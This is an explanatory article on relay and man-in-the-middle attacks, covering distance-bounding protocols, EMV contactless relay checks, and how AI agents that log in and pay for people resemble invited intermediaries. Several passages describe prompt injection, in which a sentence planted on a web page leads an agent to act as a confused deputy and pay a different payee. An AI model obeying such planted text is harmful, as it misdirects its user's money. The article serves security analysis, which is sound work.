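# Relay and man-in-the-middle attacks when AI agents log in, pay and approve for people

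## What a relay attack is, and where an agent now stands

A relay attack passes a security check by forwarding genuine messages between two honest parties, live and unaltered, so that each appears to be dealing directly with the other. The usual targets are systems that grant access or accept payment because the right object seems to be nearby, such as a bank card at a payment terminal, a pass at an office door or a key next to a car. The attacker needs neither the card nor the secret stored in it, because the real card produces the correct responses from somewhere else.

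Security researchers have studied relay attacks since the late 1980s. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person by operating websites and other software, raise the problem again. An agent that logs in or pays for somebody sits between that person and the service, where a relay attacker would have to sit, although the person asked the agent to act.

### The amateur and the two grandmasters

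In 1976 the mathematician John Conway described how someone with no talent for chess could hold their own against a grandmaster by playing two grandmasters at once by post. *Complexity of distance fraud attacks in graph-based distance bounding* (2014) tells this story with a little girl as the amateur and Fischer and Spassky as her opponents. Suppose she plays black against Fischer and white against Spassky. When Fischer posts his opening move, she sends it to Spassky as her own. She then sends Spassky's reply to Fischer, and continues this way until the end. Fischer and Spassky are in fact playing each other, so the girl finishes with either a win and a loss or two draws.

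Spassky could study her letters for a year and find no fault in them, because every move is a real grandmaster's move. He is wrong about where the moves come from. Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa point out in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (2015) that fixing in advance when each player must answer, then checking the timing, would expose her.

### Why encryption and signatures do not help

Many electronic checks use challenge and response, in which one party, the verifier, checks another, the prover. Suppose a door reader and an entry pass share a secret key K. The reader sends the pass a random number N. The pass combines N with K in a cryptographic function and returns the result, R = f(K, N). The reader does the same calculation and opens the door if the results match. N is new every time, so a recorded R cannot be reused, and an eavesdropper cannot work out K from the exchange.

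In a relay attack, two accomplices stand between the door and the pass, one at the door with a dummy pass and one beside the pass's owner with a dummy reader. The dummies relay the door's number N to the real pass, which returns its response R as it would to any reader. They relay R back, and the door opens because R is correct. Stajano, Wong and Christianson (2010), in *Multichannel protocols to prevent relay attacks*, describe this exchange and note that the accomplices succeed whether or not they can decrypt what they carry. If N and R are encrypted, the accomplices forward them as they are. A digital signature doesn't prevent the attack either. If the pass signs N with a private key, the signature that reaches the door is authentic, made a moment ago with the right key over the right number.

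Ordinary authentication checks whether someone at the other end of the connection holds the secret. Stajano and colleagues point out that a relay exploits a separate problem, how to tell whether that person is the one standing in front of the verifier. Solving it requires a response that depends on something that differs between the two ends of the relay.

Their toy example uses a banknote. The verifier asks the person in front of her for one, checks that it is genuine, reads the serial number and burns the note. She then asks for that serial number back, protected with the shared key. The accomplice facing her can have his partner request a banknote from the real prover, but that note has a different number, and the real prover will protect only the number of the note he handed over himself. Stajano and colleagues then show that the relay works again if the attackers keep a genuine note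 and slip the prover a forged copy that he does not inspect closely. They find that defences of this kind rely, often implicitly, on an alert and honest human somewhere in the exchange. Such defences are harder to rely on when a program does the checking.

Practical systems use other information in place of the serial number. Distance bounding uses a signal's round-trip time. A passkey, a login key pair that signs only for the website it was created for, uses the site's address, which the browser supplies.

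### Relay, man-in-the-middle, replay and confused deputy

A man-in-the-middle is a party on the path between two others that can read or change the messages they exchange. For example, somebody within range of an unencrypted Wi-Fi network can change the account number on an invoice before it reaches the customer. Encryption with an integrity check stops this, because an altered message fails the check.

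A relay attack is a man-in-the-middle attack in which the attacker only forwards messages. Drimer and Murdoch (2007) give an example in *Keep your enemies close*. A diner puts her bank card into a waiter's doctored terminal, which displays the price of her meal. At about the same time, the waiter's accomplice puts a counterfeit card into a jeweller's genuine terminal. The attackers pass messages between the jeweller's terminal and the diner's card, and she unknowingly buys a diamond ring that costs a hundred times as much as her lunch. Her card worked correctly, but it has no screen, so she had to rely on the waiter's terminal to see what she was paying and to whom.

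Much of the literature calls this "mafia fraud". According to *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015), many writers use that term and "relay attack" interchangeably, while others reserve "relay" for attacks that don't modify the messages. The narrower usage is useful because integrity protection stops altered messages but not messages forwarded unchanged.

Replay means recording a message and using it again later. Drimer and Murdoch describe how a shop's terminal could check the cards British banks then issued offline only by reading a fixed signature over the account details, so a copy of the signature would pass the same check. Using a fresh random number for each check prevents this. Jangid, Engelmann and Lin (2026) explain in *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* that a replay attacker only needs to have been near the target once and collected messages, while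 a relay attacker needs a live connection between two distant devices during the check.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that another party induces to misuse it. For example, an office backup service might have permission to write to every folder. A trainee without access to the payroll folder could tell the service to save a file there with the same name as the salary list, and the service would overwrite the list. The trainee wouldn't need to intercept anything or impersonate anyone. AI agents are exposed to this because they take instructions in ordinary language and also read a lot of text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, someone plants a sentence in a web page or an email and the agent follows it as an instruction.

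### What each check is for

Challenge and response guards against mistaking a copied message or old recording for the key holder. Three other checks deal with people and places.

User presence is a signal from a login device that someone made a gesture, such as touching a button. It guards against software making requests on the device with no person involved. User verification is a signal that the device also checked who that person was, by PIN or biometric. It is meant to stop a thief, or a housemate who has picked up the phone, from passing as the owner. A proximity check, the only one of the three aimed directly at relays, tests whether two devices are physically near each other, so that a terminal does not accept a distant card as the one on the counter.

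A system can have any of these without the others. A contactless card responds to a reader within range without any action by its owner, so it establishes proximity but not presence. A fingerprint on a phone establishes presence and verification, but by itself it does not establish proximity, since the phone could be on another continent. None of these signals depends on the amount, so the owner's fingerprint is the same for a payment of 120 euros as for one of 1,200.

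### Three ways to have an agent pay a bill

Suppose a person asks an agent to pay a 120-euro electricity bill on the supplier's website. The agent can be set up for this in three ways. In a signed-in session, it acts in a browser where the person has already logged in. With a remote browser, it uses a browser on another machine, typically in a data centre, and the person signs in through that browser. With a delegated credential, the agent has its own credential, issued on the person's authority and limited to, for example, one payment of up to 120 euros to this supplier before the end of the month.

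| Arrangement | Who holds the credential | Where the person is | What the electricity company sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-in session | The person. The browser keeps the proof of login, and the agent works on the strength of it | At the computer, or in the kitchen making coffee | Clicks from the customer's usual browser after a normal login |
| Remote browser | The person at the moment of login; afterwards the distant machine keeps the session | Anywhere, probably with a phone | A correct login from an unfamiliar machine |
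| Delegated credential | The agent | Possibly asleep, having given the authority earlier | A request with a limited permission attached, if the company's system can read one |

The remote browser has the same layout as the two accomplices at the door, with the prover in one place, the machine that gets access in another, and a live link between them. The company sends its login challenge to a machine in a data centre, the person at home supplies the password or the tap, and the machine sends the answer back to the company.

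Meta's agent Muse, launched in September 2026, works largely this way. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated secure computer with its own browser. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that this computer is a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and that the user can watch the browser. Who holds the credential is less clear-cut than in the table. By Meta's own account, reported by Techlicious, the virtual machine stores the user's logins so that Muse can use them without seeing the passwords, and a second system, Sentinel, reviews every internet request before it goes out.

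Muse also has some features of the delegated credential. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that it can pay with Link, a Stripe wallet that generates single-use card numbers. A dishonest shop that kept the number would gain little. An honest shop still receives the number through its ordinary payment form, and may not be able to tell from it that an agent filled in the form. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* adds that Muse asks for approval before it completes a purchase or sends an email, but does some "low-risk" tasks without asking. The person with the electricity bill would therefore expect a prompt before the 120 euros leave the account, though much of what leads up to the prompt could go unobserved.

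### How much agents buy

Purchases by AI agents are a small total but growing very fast. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that agents' orders with merchants in its network from 26 to 30 November 2026 were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. It doesn't give the number of orders, but a multiple that large suggests a tiny starting point. Stripe recorded 20 million dollars in orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), which cites the *New York Times*. That equals about one dollar in 2,000 of the 40 billion dollars in total payments Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites figures showing that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but 23% trust generative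 AI to handle transactions for them.

For relays, the way agents check out matters more than the totals. Some use a commerce protocol, in which the store knowingly hands its checkout to the agent. Others browse the store's own pages, fill in the forms and pay as a shopper would. In the week of 7 September 2026, 15% of agent orders on Forter's network went through stores' own pages. In the week of 23 November, 80% did, and Muse alone placed 53% of all agent orders. Forter advises stores against blanket challenges to automated browsers, because these now turn away real customers. It recommends judging the identity and intent behind an order instead, and recognising agents that sign their requests. An automated browser used to be a fairly good reason for suspicion, and merchants who follow this advice lose some of the benefit of that signal.

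### An invited intermediary

In the restaurant fraud, neither the diner nor the jeweller knows that anyone stands between them. When an agent pays the electricity bill, the customer knows about the agent, but the company may not. In the older literature, "terrorist fraud" is a closer match for this than mafia fraud. As Stajano and colleagues recount it, the prover is a willing accomplice, such as a citizen who feeds a stranger the right answers to an immigration officer's questions. A customer who approves a login for a remote agent does something similar for an innocent reason. Whether or not the reason is innocent, the company is wrong if it believes that its customer is sitting at the browser.

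How much that matters depends on what the service uses the belief for. The electricity company has little reason to care who clicked, as long as it gets its 120 euros. The customer's bank has more at stake, because a fraudster who talked the customer into approving a login could leave much the same traces as the agent: a correct answer from the customer's phone and a session on an unfamiliar machine.

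An agent also does more than a relay, because it reads the bill, picks the payee and fills in the amount. That makes it a man-in-the-middle the user has invited, and it can make mistakes or become a confused deputy for whoever wrote the page it is reading. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, reduces the merchant's problem to which agent this is, whom it acts for, and whether that person told it to do this. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, raises much the same problem in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026): a merchant or bank has no reliable way to tell who is behind an agent's transaction. Existing checks are narrower. Presence checks test for a gesture, verification checks for the owner, and proximity checks for distance. Which of these still mean the same thing when the user has invited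 the intermediary?

The evidence on these attacks is of very different kinds. Mathematical proofs can establish what a timing protocol guarantees, provided the hardware matches their assumptions. Laboratory attacks on payment cards show that a relay is possible, and fraud records give some idea of how often criminals use one, though only for fraud that somebody noticed and classified. Specifications for passkeys, agents' credentials and mandates (signed statements of what an agent may do for a person) set out what a conforming product must check, but they cannot show that products on sale do so. Security reviews of these specifications find design flaws but don't measure losses. Tests of agents produce failure rates for particular models under particular attacks, and these go out of date quickly. Measurements of the services that carry traffic between an agent and its model record what some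 intermediaries did while researchers were watching. Studies of approval show how much people notice before they tap, at least under the conditions of the study.

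## Theory: what distance-bounding proofs guarantee

A relay delivers genuine messages but delays them, because the door's number has to reach the distant pass, the response has to come back, and no signal travels faster than light. In distance bounding, the verifier times this exchange and calculates the prover's maximum possible distance.

Suppose the exchange takes a total time T, and the prover needs P of that to produce its answer. The signal then spent T − P travelling, half of it in each direction, so the distance is at most

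d = c × (T − P) / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. Take a pass that needs 100 nanoseconds to answer. If the reply arrives after 120 nanoseconds, the pass is at most 3 metres away. If accomplices relay the exchange to a pass 150 metres away, the journey alone takes 1,000 nanoseconds, and even with perfect equipment the reply cannot arrive before 1,100. Small timing errors matter a great deal. An error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 cm, one microsecond by 150 metres, and one millisecond by 150 km.

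Other physical clues to distance are easier to fake, as *Security of Distance-Bounding*, a survey by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, explains. An attacker can imitate a strong nearby signal by transmitting with more power. Sound travels slowly enough for cheap hardware to time it, but an attacker can relay the messages faster by radio. Timing a single trip requires synchronised clocks and a prover who reports honestly when the challenge arrived. Timing a round trip requires an accurate clock only at the verifier, and the prover doesn't have to report a time.

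P, the token's processing time, is a problem because encrypting or signing is slow and doesn't always take the same time. Avoine and colleagues give the example of a token that needs 100 milliseconds, with a variation of 0.1%. That variation is 0.1 milliseconds, or 15 km by the formula. (Their text gives 30,000 km, which looks like a slip for 30,000 metres, the one-way figure.) Protocol designers therefore do the slow cryptography before or after the timed part, and time only an exchange of one bit out and one bit back, repeated many times.

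### Two protocols, bit by bit

Brands and Chaum published the first distance-bounding protocol of this type in 1993. The prover picks n random bits, m1 to mn, and sends the verifier a commitment to them, a value that fixes the bits without revealing them. The two then run n timed rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random bit c and the prover immediately returns a bit r, which equals that round's m if c is 0 and the opposite of m if c is 1. After the last round, the prover opens the commitment and signs the whole list of challenges and responses. The verifier accepts if the signature is valid, the responses fit the committed bits and every reply arrived in time.

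The commitment stops a distant, dishonest prover from sending random replies early and choosing the m's afterwards to fit. The signature protects against an outsider. She cannot relay the timed bits because they would arrive late, so she has to guess. She can send guessed challenges to the real prover beforehand, learn every m from its replies, and then answer the verifier correctly and on time. But the prover signs the challenges it received, so the signature fails unless she guessed all n correctly. Or she can guess the replies and involve the prover afterwards, with a one-in-two chance of being right in each round. Either way, her chance of success is (1/2)^n, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds.

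A final signature takes a lot of computation for a cheap contactless token without a battery, so Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, designed a version that doesn't need the signature. The verifier sends a fresh number. Both sides feed it, together with their shared key, into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Both get the same 2n bits and arrange them in two rows of n. In each timed round the verifier sends a random bit as a challenge. The token replies with that round's bit from the first row if the challenge is 0, or from the second row if it is 1, and destroys the other bit. If the rows begin 1001 and 0111, for example, and the challenges begin 0100, the token answers 1, 1, 0, 1. The verifier checks these answers against its own copy of the rows.

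An outsider can again question the token in advance with guessed challenges. In half the rounds she guesses correctly and has the right bit ready. In the other half the token has destroyed the bit she needs, so she guesses it and is right half the time. Her chance of success is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 per round and (3/4)^n over n rounds. Over 20 rounds that is about 1 in 315, and a designer would need 49 rounds to match the one in a million that Brands and Chaum's protocol reaches in 20. Hancke and Kuhn suggest an n between 80 and 256, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key.

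Noise can corrupt radio pulses, and a verifier that required every answer to be correct would reject honest tokens, so it may accept any token that gets at least k of the n answers right. This tolerance also helps attackers. By Hancke and Kuhn's formula, a guessing attacker succeeds 9% of the time against a verifier that accepts at least 18 correct answers out of 20, compared with 0.32% if all 20 must be correct. The attack success rate quoted for a protocol in general can therefore differ a lot from the rate for an installation with a particular error tolerance.

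### Four frauds

Researchers sort attacks on these protocols by who is dishonest and who is near the verifier. The table gives the four main types, with examples from *Survey of Distance Bounding Protocols and Threats* by Brelurut, Gerault and Lafourcade.

| Fraud | Who cheats | Who is near the verifier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | The prover, alone | Nobody | A convict under house arrest makes an electronic bracelet appear to be at home |
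| Mafia fraud | An outsider, against an honest prover who is far away | The outsider | Someone at the till pays with the card of a customer at the back of the queue |
| Terrorist fraud | A distant prover and an accomplice | The accomplice | A locker's owner helps a friend open it once, in a way the friend can't repeat |
| Distance hijacking | A distant prover who exploits honest provers without their knowledge | The honest provers | Somebody forges an alibi |

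Mafia fraud here covers the guessing strategies above as well as plain relaying. *Secure Contactless Payment*, by Kılınç and Vaudenay, describes how a cardholder could profit from distance fraud in a shop, even though seeming to stand at the counter gains him little in itself. He buys something from far away, then tells the bank that a thief must have relayed or cloned the card. He proves with genuine evidence that he was in another city at the time, and the bank refunds him.

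Before distance hijacking was identified, researchers considered a protocol secure if it resisted the other three frauds. In *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*, Cremers, Rasmussen and Čapkun (2012) noticed that the timed bits usually don't identify their sender. A dishonest prover can let an honest prover near the verifier answer the timed rounds, then put his own identity into the untimed messages. The verifier then attributes the honest prover's distance to the dishonest one. Cremers and colleagues list ten vulnerable protocols from 1994 to 2010, including three versions of Brands and Chaum's. Their repairs for that family need no extra messages or cryptographic operations. They also show that any distance-bounding protocol becomes vulnerable if a different one runs in the same environment, a problem that no single protocol's designer can fix alone.

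### How the protocols compare, and why willing helpers are hard to stop

Avoine and colleagues analysed twelve protocols with the same method. The table converts their results for four of them into odds for 20 rounds. Where the prover is dishonest, they have full control of the device but only one attempt.

| Protocol | Mafia fraud | Distance fraud | Terrorist fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brands and Chaum | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 | Always succeeds |
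| Hancke and Kuhn | 1 in 315 | 1 in 315 | Always succeeds |
| Swiss-Knife | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 315 | 1 in 315 |
| SKI ("pro" version) | 1 in 3,325 | 1 in 315 | 1 in 3,325 |

No protocol is best at everything. Avoine and colleagues scored each protocol on seven criteria: resistance to three frauds, whether it needs a slow final phase, whether its timed messages are single bits, the total number of bits exchanged, and memory use. They discarded any protocol that another one beat. Six survived, including Brands and Chaum's and Swiss-Knife. Hancke and Kuhn's did not, although many later designs build on it because it demands little of the token.

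These odds describe the best attacks known, and for most protocols nobody had proved that better ones don't exist. In a survey of 42 protocols from 1993 to 2015, Brelurut and colleagues improved more than 24 of the known attacks. Some of these improvements exploit a gap in the reasoning behind many designs, which assumes only that the function producing the two rows is pseudorandom. A function can meet that definition and still return two identical rows for one special input. A dishonest prover who knows that input can send every reply before the challenge arrives, because the replies no longer depend on the challenge, so the distance fraud always succeeds. Nobody would choose such a function by accident, but its existence shows that pseudorandomness alone is too weak an assumption to prove that these designs resist distance fraud.

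The attacks marked "always succeeds" in the last column work because the distant prover can give an accomplice next to the verifier what she needs to answer instantly and correctly. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, he computes the two rows and sends both to her before the timing starts. She can't use the rows in a later run or work out the key from them. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, he tells her the committed bits and signs the list afterwards. Hancke and Kuhn acknowledge this weakness and assume that the prover has no accomplice closer to the verifier.

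No protocol can stop a prover from giving an accomplice the key, so the usual aim is to make that the only way to help. Bussard and Bagga's *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2004) was an early attempt at this. In the version that Avoine and colleagues analyse, the second row is the prover's private key encrypted under the first row, so anybody who holds both rows can compute the key. A prover who wants to keep the key secret can pass on only one row. The accomplice then knows the answer in half the rounds and guesses in the others. The idea was influential, but Avoine and colleagues report a later attack on this protocol in which prover and accomplice succeed half the time, however many rounds the verifier runs.

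Researchers also disagree about what it means for a protocol to resist terrorist fraud. On the popular understanding, any help the prover gives an accomplice must reveal the key. Some formal definitions require instead that the help give the accomplice an advantage in later attempts without the prover. Another requires that someone could reconstruct the secret by pooling what all the nearby participants knew over several successful runs. Avoine and colleagues find one definition so strict that no protocol meets it. They also find it unrealistic, because it doesn't allow the prover and accomplice to communicate during the timed rounds. Some of the definitions imply one another, others can't be compared, and researchers have revised their own, so a claim that a protocol "resists terrorist fraud" means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

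### What the proofs take for granted

The first assumption is that the key stays in the device. Hancke and Kuhn assume that an attacker can reach the shared key only through the radio interface. The mathematics does not tie the key to a person, so if someone copies the key, the formula still gives a correct distance, but to whichever device holds a copy.

Processing time must also be predictable, and the verifier must not overestimate it. If the verifier subtracts 100 nanoseconds for P but a dishonest prover uses faster hardware that answers in 10 nanoseconds, the prover can be 13.5 metres further away than the verifier believes. An outsider can try a similar attack on an honest token that takes its clock signal from the reader. By running the token at double speed, she might fit in two sessions and collect both rows. Hancke and Kuhn propose either a filter that rejects a clock running that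 fast or a second fresh number, supplied by the token, so that no two sessions produce the same rows.

The guarantee depends on the radio channel as much as on the protocol. Ordinary contactless cards use a bandwidth of roughly 300 kHz, which Hancke and Kuhn estimate can resolve distance only to about a kilometre, so they propose very short, wideband pulses instead. *So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) shows that avoidable delays in the channel also undermine the guarantee. For example, a receiver often waits until the middle of a bit to decide whether it is a 0 or a 1, and an attacker who decides sooner can use the difference to hide the relay's delay. Clulow and colleagues also break several published protocols in which a dishonest prover can start sending guessed bits before receiving the challenge.

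Finally, the verifier must be honest. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol convinces the verifier that the token is near but gives nobody else any evidence. This is fine for a door because its owner also owns the reader. In a shop, the terminal does the timing, but the bank that issued the card relies on the result.

### When the terminal is dishonest

Mastercard's specifications include a relay-resistant protocol in which the terminal times an exchange with the card and stops the payment if the exchange takes too long. But the terminal belongs to a merchant who wants the payment to go through whether or not the card is nearby, and the bank receives no proof that the timing was done. A dishonest merchant can therefore skip the check and cooperate with the relay. Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues call this collusive relaying in *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments*.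 It resembles terrorist fraud, except that the verifier helps the attacker instead of the prover doing so.

One defence is to have the timing done by a chip that the merchant can't control, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is tamper-resistant hardware that can sign a message together with the current time. In the preferred version, PayBCR, the terminal first sends the TPM a random number, and the TPM returns it signed with a time, t1. The terminal sends a shortened form of this signature to the card as the challenge. When the card replies with its own random number, the terminal passes that to the TPM, which signs it with a second time, t2. The card also signs the transaction, including the challenge and the time limit built into the card. The bank checks all the signatures and accepts the payment only if t2 − t1 is within the limit, so a terminal that skips the check can no longer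 hide a long delay. The card needs no changes, so banks wouldn't have to reissue any.

The security proof by Boureanu and colleagues covers any number of dishonest terminals and allows cards and readers to move during the check, which earlier models did not. In essence, if the bank accepts a payment from an honest card through an honest TPM, somebody has compared the two times, and the interval between them was at least as long as a signal needs to travel from the TPM to the card and back. Because proofs about time and place are hard to automate, they show that this statement is equivalent to one about order alone, that the card must have done something between the two timestamps. ProVerif, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols, can check that condition, and it took under a second to confirm it for PayBCR.

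A related design in which the card checks the times did less well. The bank never learned which TPM was involved, so Boureanu and colleagues could not state the security property until they added the TPM's identity and the two times to the card's message. Even then, the bank could accept a payment in which a dishonest card posed as the TPM.

Tests of a working implementation show how much the guarantee depends on P. The card took 13.4 milliseconds on average to process the timed command, with a standard deviation of 1.85 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 280 km by the formula. Both Mastercard's protocol and PayBCR stopped relays that added 10 milliseconds or more, but neither could reliably stop one that added less than 5. Ten milliseconds corresponds to 1,500 km, so in practice the check catches slow relay equipment, such as a pair of ordinary phones, but doesn't usefully measure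 distance. Laboratory tests and fraud records are needed to find out how much relay protection real cards have.

### What the distance leaves out

Even a perfect distance-bounding proof establishes only that a device holding a particular key was within a certain distance of the verifier's clock during a short interval. It doesn't establish who controlled the device at the time, or whether its owner knew what it was approving.

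Kılınç and Vaudenay encounter the first of these limits when they define security for contactless payment. They drop the requirement that an honest card pays only when a terminal is close to it, because a dishonest merchant can satisfy it by carrying a terminal up to somebody's pocket outside the shop and taking a payment without the cardholder noticing. They call the resulting property "almost-secure". It would help if the terminal could prove that it was in its shop, but current terminals can't.

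The definitions require the bank, the terminal and the card to agree on the transaction, which prevents a merchant from showing the card one amount and the bank another. In the restaurant fraud, though, all three would agree on the price of the ring, which the diner never meant to buy.

In the electricity bill example from the previous section, the agent works in a signed-in session on the customer's own computer. If the supplier's login requires a phone or security key near that computer, the check passes correctly, because no relay has taken place. But the key can still be 30 cm from the computer while the customer is in the kitchen and the agent, misled by a sentence on a web page, fills in a different payee.

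A distance check with a limit of a few metres would fail between a customer's phone and a remote browser in a data centre 1,000 km away, because a signal needs at least 6.7 milliseconds for the round trip. It would fail in the same way if a criminal ran the remote machine, since the timing contains no information about whether the customer chose it. A designer could instead have the phone prove that it is near the customer's own laptop. That check would pass, but the logged-in session would still be on the remote machine. Actual logins use Bluetooth instead of a timed radio signal, and what a nearby phone proves in them depends on the login specifications.

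With a delegated credential, the agent is the prover and holds its own key. Distance bounding could show at most that the agent's server is close to the electricity company's, which is irrelevant to both parties. The electricity company needs to know whether the credential allows this payment, and timing cannot establish that.

None of these researchers had AI agents in mind, so comparing terrorist fraud with voluntary delegation is an inference from their definitions. In terrorist fraud, the helper gives assistance that works now but is useless later, as the locker's owner does for his friend. Sensible delegation is similarly limited. A customer may want an agent to be able to pay one supplier up to 120 euros this month without learning a password that would let it do anything else. Cryptographers defend against terrorist fraud by ensuring that anyone who helps at all gives away the key.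 The same defence in a login would force the customer to either do everything personally or give the agent full access.

Terrorist fraud works because the verifier wrongly believes the key holder is present. An electricity company that receives a request under the agent's own credential, and can read that credential, has no such false belief, so nobody is defrauding it. The remote browser is closer to terrorist fraud, but the access can last longer. The locker's owner helps open the door once, while the customer's tap opens a session that the distant machine can use until it expires.

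## Laboratory tests and fraud records: relay attacks on payment cards

Drimer and Murdoch tested the restaurant fraud, in which a diner's card pays for a stranger's diamond ring, on Britain's live payment system. As they report in *Keep your enemies close*, they took a doctored terminal and a counterfeit card to a shop that had an ordinary working terminal. With the consent of the merchant and the cardholder, the counterfeit card went into the shop's terminal while the real card was in the doctored one, and the payment went through. The BBC's consumer programme *Watchdog* broadcast one of their demonstrations on 6 February 2007.

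Drimer and Murdoch also tested a handheld card reader of the kind that British banks gave customers to generate codes for online banking. It worked reliably through the relay even when they added three seconds of delay to each response. A signal could travel beyond the Moon and back in that time (450,000 km each way), so the reader's timing did not ensure that the card was nearby.

Card fraud cost British banks £428 million in 2006, but in 2007 APACS, the British payment association, said it knew of no relay attacks on chip cards in the country. Drimer and Murdoch thought this was because criminals had easier options, such as stealing cards, intercepting them in the post or impersonating the cardholder. They expected criminals to turn to harder methods as banks closed off the easy ones. Their test showed that the system accepted relayed payments, but not how often a crooked waiter would get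 away with one, because everybody in the shop was cooperating.

### Defences on offer in 2007

Customers had no realistic chance of spotting a doctored terminal, because by May 2007 Visa had approved 304 terminal designs from 88 manufacturers. Cashiers had a better chance, because the number on the counterfeit card would not match the one on the receipt. But cashiers had learned to look away while customers typed their PINs, and customers were usually told not to let anyone else handle their card, in case somebody copied it. A shop selling software or music also had little reason to check, because it lost almost nothing if the bank later reversed the sale.

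Anderson and Bond had proposed giving the customer an "electronic attorney", a small device that sits between her card and the terminal, displays the amount the terminal is actually charging and waits for her to press a button. With it, the diner would have seen the price of the ring. Drimer and Murdoch thought a phone could do the same job, since the customer controls it and its screen is large enough to show the merchant's name as well. They also warned that malware might make phones unsafe for payments.

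Drimer and Murdoch's own defence adapts Hancke and Kuhn's distance-bounding protocol, which uses two rows of secret bits, to the metal contacts of a chip card. The customer and the cashier don't have to do anything new. The terminal times 64 one-bit exchanges and can reject the card if a single answer is wrong or late, so an attacker who guesses succeeds with probability (3/4)^64, roughly 1 in 100 million. Drimer and Murdoch built a prototype and calculated that even an attacker with perfect equipment would have to be within about 6 metres. The extra circuitry was small enough for an ordinary card.

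They saw that a good protocol would not be enough. Until every terminal supported it, the bank could choose whether to accept payments made without the timing check. Under British practice at the time, customers were liable for fraudulent payments made with the correct PIN, so a bank could keep accepting payments without the check, knowing that the customer carried the risk.

### The relay check in the contactless standard

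Chip cards follow a standard called EMV, after its founders Europay, Mastercard and Visa. Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025) count 12.8 billion EMV cards and more than 2,500 pages of contactless specification in *SoK*, a review of attacks on contactless card payments. Each card network has its own version of the contactless protocol, called a kernel. Contactless payment made relaying easier because the attacker no longer has to get the customer's card into a tampered card reader, and can replace the counterfeit card with a phone, which looks to a cashier like any other phone payment.

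Mastercard's kernel has included a relay check since 2016. Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Practical EMV relay protection*. The terminal sends the card a random number and starts a clock. The card returns its own random number, the shortest and longest times it should need to process the request, and an estimate of the transmission time. If the answer arrives in time, the payment continues. If it is late, the terminal asks again, and after three late answers it stops the payment as a suspected relay. The card signs the timing figures, so an attacker can't raise the time limit.

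The limit comes from the card because some cards answer faster than others, and a single limit long enough for the slowest card would give a relay plenty of extra time with the fastest. Terminals add their own settings. The terminal software of Amadis, a payment-technology company, has a minimum and a maximum grace period and an expected transmission time. Suppose a card usually answers in 25 milliseconds, its signed limit is 30, and the terminal allows 5 more, for a total of 35. A relay that adds 40 milliseconds brings the response time to 65 and fails, while one that adds 8 brings it to 33 and passes.

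### How strong the check is

In tests by Boureanu and colleagues, this check became reliable once a relay added somewhere between 5 and 10 milliseconds. Smaller delays were hard to tell from the normal variation in honest payments. The whole exchange took 24.4 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1. They assumed a limit halfway between the average honest time and the average relayed time, which for a 10-millisecond relay is 5 milliseconds above the honest average. If the timings follow a bell curve, about 1 honest payment in 100 then exceeds the limit at the first attempt, and about 1 relayed payment in 100 slips under it. For a 5-millisecond relay, both figures rise to about 1 in 8, which is probably too high for a shop to accept. Allowing three attempts makes it unlikely that an honest payment will be refused, but it also gives the relay three chances to pass.

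Relays built from ordinary phones are much slower than this. Boureanu and colleagues cite earlier work that measured delays of 36 to 100 milliseconds. They also built their own phone relay and tried it on a commercial terminal without the check. The terminal accepted payments from a card 20 metres away. The payments took three seconds on average, and about 2% failed.

Radu and colleagues were less reassured, because they also varied the card's position. They held a test card at six distances from the reader, between 5 and 31 millimetres, and at five angles, and timed it 20 times in each position. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation as a distance, calculated with the distance-bounding formula.

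| Exchange timed | Average | Standard deviation | The same as a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard's check, first attempt | 53.0 ms | 13.2 ms | about 2,000 km |
| Mastercard's check, second attempt | 40.1 ms | 15.7 ms | about 2,400 km |
| A simpler, lower-level exchange that sets up the connection | 1.12 ms | 0.0009 ms | about 140 m |

The distance between card and reader affected the response time substantially, and the angle mattered much less. A well-placed relayed card can therefore respond sooner than a badly placed card without a relay. Radu and colleagues relayed the test card ten times, and three of the responses took between 68 and 77 milliseconds. This is within the range for payments without a relay, the slowest of which took 80 milliseconds.

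Ten attempts with one test card show that the ranges overlap, but they are too few to estimate how often a criminal would succeed against a card issued by a bank. Boureanu and colleagues had not varied the card's position, which probably explains part of the difference. They also used a test card supplied by Mastercard, whereas Radu and colleagues bought theirs from a vendor. Mastercard told Radu and colleagues that newer cards would be faster and therefore much harder to relay, and that the three attempts were partly meant to help customers who hold the card badly.

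Visa proposed a relay check that doesn't use timing. The card signs an identifier that it also sends when the connection starts, on the assumption that an attacker's device can't easily present the same identifier. Radu and colleagues showed that a modified phone can present it. Visa replied that its proposal was meant to stop off-the-shelf phones.

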